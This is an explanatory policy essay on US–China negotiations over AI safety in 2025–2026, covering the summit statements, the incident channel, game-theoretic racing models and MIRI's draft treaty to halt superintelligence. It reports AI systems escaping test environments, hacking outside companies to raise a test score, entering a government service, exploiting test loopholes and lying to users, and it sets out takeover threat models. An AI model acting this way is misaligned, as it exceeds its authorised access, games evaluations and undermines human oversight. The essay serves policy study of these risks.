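# Can the United States and China agree on AI alignment during a trade war?

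## What an agreement on AI alignment could cover

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each worries about what the other will do with it. At their summits in 2026, they agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Whether such talks can keep advanced AI safe and under human control depends partly on what the two sides try to agree on. Some agreements would require very little of them, while others would require them to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres.

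The tariff fight of 2025 has become a truce that the United States and China renew for short periods. China has suspended an additional 24 percent tariff on American goods until January 10, 2027, but kept a 10 percent tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Washington has also extended its suspensions, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs* for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. According to Ma, the measures the two governments have suspended include some export controls, which limit sales of goods and technology abroad.

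### Alignment, loss of control and misuse

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and keeping it open to human correction. This is difficult because developers train modern models on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They then test whether the model behaves as they wanted, but the tests can miss unwanted behaviour.

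Loss of control is a failure of alignment so serious that people can no longer stop or correct the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the usual argument for why it might happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek both, and people would be an obstacle. People disagree about how hard this is to prevent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that no evidence can settle the question before sufficiently capable systems exist.

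Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants to do harm. Making a model more obedient does not protect against a malicious user and may make the model more useful to one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: takeover by a misaligned system, deliberate misuse of an aligned one, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, an accumulation of smaller disruptions until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They argue that technical work on alignment, by itself, removes only the danger of takeover.

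An agreement on alignment in the strict sense would therefore leave out much of what the governments want to discuss. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing the planned talks in May 2026, spoke of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which is a concern about misuse. Xi Jinping has singled out "technological loss of control", according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

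Both dangers cross borders. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That case was mild and involved two allied countries. Elmgren and Koh describe worse ones, in which thieves steal a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and copies spread across the world, or a hijacked AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once.

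A country's response to an AI failure could do more damage than the failure itself. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gave a more ordinary example in which an autonomous American military system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and starts to behave oddly. The Chinese navy would see a hostile act unless somebody quickly told it otherwise, and even then it might not believe the message.

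### From shared methods to verified limits

The least demanding agreement is to exchange safety methods, meaning ways to train, test or supervise a model so that it stays under control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both countries gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

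AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the systems they make safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. This makes models both better behaved and more useful. A government that believes it is ahead therefore has to ask, for each method, whether sharing it would help its rival catch up. Outside government, plenty of exchange still happens. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and some of that work is on AI safety.

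The two countries could agree to warn each other of particular AI failures. Elmgren and Koh would define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow deterioration. They would keep the warnings voluntary and technical, and leave questions of blame to other channels. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that advocates usually cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which dates from a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, as the model.

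Even a bare warning that a model has escaped from a test and entered a foreign network reveals that the country's developers have a model able to do so. The government that sends it also can no longer keep an embarrassing incident quiet. The channel has to work when relations are bad, and earlier ones failed at such times. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The military's telephone link requires 48 hours' notice of a call. According to EconoTimes, public statements up to mid-November 2026 did not specify who would staff the new channel or how serious an incident had to be to warrant using it.

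Under common testing standards, both countries would check their models for the same dangers in comparable ways. Writing down what both sides already know carries little risk, but Bucknall and colleagues show that testing together is riskier. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival can use those techniques to improve its own models. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" is valuable in tests, and some developers have since built it into their products. A good test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous system a way to measure progress, and tests of hacking ability may expose weak points in a country's own networks. Tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems, but they don't cover the worst dangers.

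Binding standards would require a developer to hold back a model that failed. That is a larger concession than sharing test results, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is little to gain from learning that a system is unsafe if nobody can stop its development or release.

Limits on particular uses of AI leave a government free to build what it likes. Xi and President Joe Biden already set one such limit in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but Ford's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) describes only a commitment about the decision itself. The difference is large in practice, because under the narrower reading software could still sort the radar and satellite data on which a president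 has minutes to act.

Such a limit requires neither side to reveal anything about its models. The parties give up speed in a crisis and perhaps a military advantage. Each also has to take the other's word, since outsiders cannot see what software a command system runs. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals from September 2026 that would also require human control over consequential cyberattacks. Compliance with that requirement would be even harder to judge, because governments rarely admit to cyberattacks.

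Verified limits on development are the most demanding option. The two countries might set a ceiling on compute, the processing power used to train a model, or agree not to train systems beyond a certain level of ability until both are satisfied that they can control them. Each country would have to give up the chance to pull ahead, which is what they are competing for, and let the other check that it is keeping the agreement.

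Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors sent to certify how much compute a data centre holds might also learn what hardware it uses, where that hardware is vulnerable and which security systems protect it. A rival that helped to design the checking equipment could also hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. They suggest developing the equipment in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, and confining each check to agreed facts. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limits surveillance flights to certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues rate joint research on verification as one of the easier forms of cooperation, easier than joint testing. Such research would still leave both countries far from accepting inspections.

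### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose the United States trains a stronger model to find and repair flaws in its power grid's software. The same model could find flaws in China's grid, and officials in Beijing cannot tell from outside whether Washington intends to use it that way. If they prepare for that possibility by speeding up their own programme, officials in Washington will soon be just as unsure of China's intentions.

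Some of those who favour a race believe that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its owner dominate every other country. For anyone who believes this, coming second is intolerable. The resulting haste reduces safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models how to make AI safe before the next one replaces it.

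A small example shows how much confidence restraint requires. Two governments each choose between racing and restraint, which here means holding back the next model until safety work has caught up. The figures are illustrative and give each outcome's value to the government making the choice.

| Own choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

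Joint restraint is the best result for both governments. A government that races alone gains a lead but has little time to make its system safe, so its payoff is 3.

Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. Restraint brings 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing if the rival races, so its expected value is 4*p*. Racing brings 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so its expected value is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at one half expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it will race even though it most wants joint restraint. At four fifths, the values are 3.2 and 2.8, and it will hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

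If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, a lone lead is worth more than shared safety. The expected value of racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint, worth 4*p*, would do better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since it earns 5 instead of 4 against a restrained rival and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, when joint restraint would have given them 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round racing is the better choice even for a government certain that its rival will show restraint.

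The first question is which game each government thinks it is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind and 2 for a joint race. They then argue that the dangers of a race justify cutting the 2 to 1. Racing would still be each government's best move, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. That would change if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3. They give reasons to expect a smaller payoff, since a narrow lead may not bring dominance and a rival that is falling behind can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. A government that expects to lose control of a hastily built system also has less to gain from building it first, while one that thinks alignment is easy will see a larger gain.

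*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages and finds considerable overlap in the risks they identify and the governance approaches they propose. The American AI Action Plan of 2025, however, has "Winning the Race" in its title. Published policy is also weak evidence of what either government would do with a large lead in AI.

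The second question is what would raise each government's confidence in the other's restraint. If both see an assurance game, that confidence decides the outcome, and at present it is low. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Reassurances are unlikely to raise either side's confidence above two thirds. Verification could help by giving each side evidence of the other's restraint and by limiting the damage if the other cheats. If early detection let a deceived government recover enough to get 1 instead of 0 in the first example, the confidence it needed would fall from two thirds to one half.

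## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024, and nothing they have agreed since then lets either side check what the other is doing. They have made one statement about nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and promised to set up an incident channel. They announced most of this separately, in fact sheets, press briefings and television interviews, and their accounts of the same meeting often differ.

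### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks about AI. Officials held the talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs.

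The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China put its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with a supporting role for the bodies that handle AI at home, such as the science ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady its relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks. The Americans wanted a narrower conversation about safety, misuse and security.

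Afterwards the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and in diplomatic language "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed. The Americans had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, but gave no details in public. Geopolitechs suspects they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. The two sides also disagreed about who should write international rules. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the Americans avoided endorsing that and spoke instead of a "global consensus".

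The governments later agreed to hold a second round but had not held it by the time Biden left office in January 2025. The Geneva meeting had produced no project for officials to continue, so a new administration could let the talks lapse without cancelling anything. No single dispute seems to have ended them.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement before then, to maintain human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They made it at their last meeting, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. The White House's wording, "decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons", supports Ford's narrower reading, under which AI may still process the warnings that reach a president. The leaders did not say how either country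 would put the principle into practice.

### The gap, and the Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump's return to office did not revive the Geneva talks, although some observers had expected it to. Geopolitechs found that Washington was lukewarm about AI safety and much more interested in negotiating over chips and compute.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 followed that pattern. The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed sales of computer chips, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Xi named AI as an area where the two countries could cooperate, but no talks followed that winter.

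In spring 2026 the two governments gained a new reason to talk when the American developer Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded Mythos as the first model to take over one of its simulated company networks. A few weeks later, CNBC asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States would handle the AI revolution. He said that Mythos was a sudden jump in ability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, then immediately turned to the planned discussion of guardrails with China. Geopolitechs had already published an article on whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue. Bessent's remarks are good evidence that American officials were thinking about Mythos, but weaker evidence that it caused the talks, because the summit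 would have gone ahead anyway and the Chinese government did not give the model as a reason.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new bodies for managing trade and investment, but it does not mention AI. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments.

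Trump and Bessent confirmed this only in interviews, and in different terms. Trump spent most of his answer to Fox News on the American lead. He said it was hard to set guardrails while the two countries were competing, but ended by saying he wanted some. Bessent described a "protocol" for best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said that everything American developers had done so far with their government on safety had been voluntary. If that remains so, Washington can tell Beijing what its companies are doing but has little power to promise that they will continue.

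Chinese commentary gave the summit more weight. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the summit had put AI on a more pragmatic footing. That was a reasonable hope in May, but the two governments had not yet published an agenda or date, and neither had named a lead negotiator.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials discussed AI in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Responsibility for AI had therefore moved to the trade teams from the diplomats and security officials who led the Geneva talks. The US Treasury Secretary now spoke for both the AI talks and the tariff negotiations. Because the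 trade teams meet often, this arrangement gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but it also puts AI before negotiators whose main business is tariffs.

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then published what they had agreed on AI. In both texts, the two countries establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a direct channel for incidents. The texts are similar enough to suggest that officials drafted them together. Beijing's version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Washington's appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it.

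The two announcements differ in small ways that could matter later. China called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", which allows for an earlier meeting. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted earlier conversations, presumably including those in New York, as part of the dialogue.

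The term "super intelligence" was Trump's idea. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term instead, and headlines such as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) treated it as common ground. But China's own list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention any agreement on terminology.

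The difference in terms could cause trouble in an emergency. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident". The White House evidently means the same thing as China does, because it uses the new term for today's technology as well. Still, one agreed definition would help officials decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

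Neither text names an event that prompted the channel, though there were several candidates. In June, in the Australian case described earlier, an OpenAI model entered a government service during a test. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) linked its mention of AI incidents to a separate report on six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour at OpenAI. These cases made the idea of a warning line easier to explain and probably contributed to the agreement, but no official has publicly said that they did.

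The governments left open who would staff the channel and when to use it, and they made no commitment about how either country should test or restrict its models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua listed that agreement separately from the eight main results and without mentioning AI.

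The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit and called the Chinese statement light on detail in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. The story also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who gave more weight to the administrative steps. He said the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than a friendship between two presidents. His point would be stronger if the two governments had named the working-level officials and set a timetable. Three days after the visit ended, China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

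### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

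This went beyond the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views. It was also one government's expectation, and Bessent phrased it that way. He said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, so it was apparently still a plan more than six weeks after the summit. He told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. Since May, his aim had shifted from keeping models out of the hands of non-state actors to avoiding a misunderstanding between governments, which is much closer to the purpose of an incident channel.

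### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the last day of the 2026 APEC summit, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. They had agreed in September to attend each other's summits, which explains the meeting's timing better than any event in AI does. It is harder to establish what they agreed about AI in Shenzhen than at either of their earlier meetings that year, because the two governments did not publish matching texts.

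In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and it does not indicate whether the plan will cover AI.

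Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). The English version omits this remark. Listed with farm products and energy, the technology looks more like a field for business than a shared danger. The report uses Trump's term when relaying his remarks and the ordinary Chinese word for AI when relaying Xi's, which is further evidence that Beijing has not adopted the new name. It lists Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade, among the senior Chinese officials present.

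The American account comes from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its quotations are second-hand. By Trump's account, the two leaders like the idea of guardrails but have not discussed what they would be. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation that would suppress SI. The White House published *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a release promoting an interview he gave to Fox News from Shenzhen.

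Bessent made a more definite claim on November 20, when he told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Reuters story on the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the best source for the claim because it quotes a member of Trump's cabinet at length. If Bessent is right, this is the two governments' most important agreement on AI since Lima. It would cover any major use of force, including a nuclear strike, while the Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons.

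His wording varied. He said at one point that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would bar a drone from picking a target by itself, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation the drone was part of. "Involved" is also vague, since it might mean approving each strike, being able to stop one, or simply having switched the system on. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

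Xinhua's two reports don't mention the commitment either. Perhaps Xi agreed in private and Beijing preferred not to publish it, as governments often do with military matters. Or perhaps Xi said roughly what Xinhua reported, that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent turned a general remark into an agreement about military operations. Until a Chinese official repeats the commitment, it's safest to treat it as an American report of a conversation. Bessent saw no tension between the understanding and the AI race. In the same interview, he argued that American developers had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computers.

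The joint declaration that the leaders issued with Vladimir Putin later that day was an obvious place to record such a commitment. In it, they said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin remarked that the text would not force anyone to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a Newsweek article, lists the declaration's points as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old vow about nuclear war, with nothing on human control of AI.

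### The dialogue due in November

It is unclear whether officials held the AI session promised for November. Neither Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen nor Reuters' account of what Bessent told CNBC after the trip mentions one. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the session. Yonhap had read the White House's September wording that way, and Bessent said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. In that case, the session was a few minutes of a conversation that also covered Taiwan, tariffs, farm goods and Iran, and it did not lead to the published exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. If specialists met separately, the two governments have said little about it.

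The public knows less about the dialogue now than it did in 2024. That year, both governments announced that they had met, and each published its own summary, even though they had achieved little. Two and a half years later, with relations apparently warmer, outsiders cannot tell whether the second session of 2026 happened or, if it did, who attended.

### Binding, stated and planned

The table sorts the results so far by how firm they are. None is legally binding. The two countries have not signed a treaty on AI, and neither would face a penalty for ignoring what its leader said at a summit.

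| Result | Who has announced it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, November 2024 | Stated |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent | Stated by the American side only |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Stated by the American side only, without a definition |
| AI always under human control | Xi | Stated by the Chinese side as an aim |
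| AI (or SI) dialogue | Both governments, September 2026 | Established; November session unclear |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | Planned |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent | Planned, by the American account |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both governments, September 2026 | Planned |
| Action plan for "strategic stability" | Xinhua | Planned; no known AI content |

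A political statement still has value. A leader who has publicly said that people will control nuclear decisions suffers political damage at home and abroad for reversing the policy, and officers on both sides can cite the statement when they write their own rules. Statements carry more weight when both governments have published them, which makes the Lima statement the firmest item in the table. It is also the oldest, and the president who made it was succeeded by one who has shown little attachment to his policies.

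The incident channel has the best chance of being set up, because both governments have committed to it in nearly the same words and it would require little from either. Two offices with telephone numbers and a short list of reportable events would be enough to start.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expected the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be the main unfinished business, and Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

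## The case for a binding agreement with limits and inspections

Nothing that Trump and Xi have agreed to would stop either country from building an AI system that nobody can control. Some researchers think this omission matters more than everything in the agreements. In their view, nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so the country that builds one first will lose along with everyone else. If they are right, both governments would gain from a binding agreement to stop trying to build one, with inspections to show each that the other had stopped.

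The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, has drafted such an agreement in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of each article, with reasons and precedents for it.

### Why the winner would lose too

The argument starts from how developers make models. The training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can inspect them to work out how the model will act in a situation unlike its training, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at much easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking leading models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping the models from exploiting loopholes in their tests and lying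 to users. Developers can find and correct such faults in a weak system, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal might leave nobody able to correct it.

Scher and colleagues, who don't claim that disaster is certain, argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far beyond what governments accept from any other technology. To illustrate why a risk of that size could be enough to justify restraint, suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, a safe superintelligence of its own at 10, and extinction at −100. If *q* is the probability that the first superintelligence kills everyone, then racing against a restrained rival is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This falls below 4 once *q* passes about 5.5 percent, and is −1 at 10 percent. A government that accepts these figures is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma, and will hold back if it is confident that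 its rival will.

The United States would gain little by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let the rest of the world continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the two countries have to stop together and then bring in everyone else.

### The draft treaty

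Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting compute instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that AI chips perform.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
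| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Many models already exceeded the ceiling when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let people keep using those models, and its technical staff could make exceptions for safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars.

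To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft would allow unmonitored clusters of up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore train small models without monitoring, but training a large one would be impractically slow.

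Each government would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on its territory and move it into a declared facility. It would then update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Concentrating the chips in a few places makes them easier to inspect, and easier to disable if a government breaks the treaty.

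A limit on compute would not last without a limit on research, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need permission to train it. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress at the usual rate. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but think it unavoidable. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the relevant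 skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

The same trend has already reduced the draft's safety margin. A year after publication, a training run at the ceiling should produce a model about as capable as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have produced at publication, which is the amount DeepSeek-V3 used. Negotiators would need to lower the ceiling to restore the original margin.

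The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council and could later admit other countries to it. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The head of that staff could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could follow the rules without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

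The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solved alignment problems and broad agreement on the methods. They don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so Washington and Beijing would start with measures to build confidence and make their AI work more transparent, then take more demanding steps as political support grew, until they reached the full agreement.

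The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026 would fit the first of these stages. But telling a rival about a dangerous model is very different from agreeing not to build it. The two governments could spend years on the early stages and get no closer to a halt, while the chips and techniques the treaty is meant to control kept spreading.

### Calls from companies and scientists

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its training because of the incident.

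A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. He has since proposed legislation of his own.

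In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked only that the United States back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, a treaty or a limit on compute. They also did not name China, though they wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text with comments from signers and critics. It includes the argument that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow them.

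The letter's vagueness helped attract signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of support for anything like MIRI's treaty. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but complained, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that it was still too soft. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to stop before automated AI research got out of control.

By then the American government had shown that it could hold back a company's product. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model. A government that can do this has some of the legal power it would need to carry out a treaty, although MIRI's draft would stop a model before training, not before release.

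OpenAI's executives had already gone further than the letter. In June, *Built for broad benefit*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when safety work needed time. In September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promised to push for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. Neither text mentions China. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that Washington lead the work on global standards, and *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raised the question of whether Beijing would trust Washington to do so.

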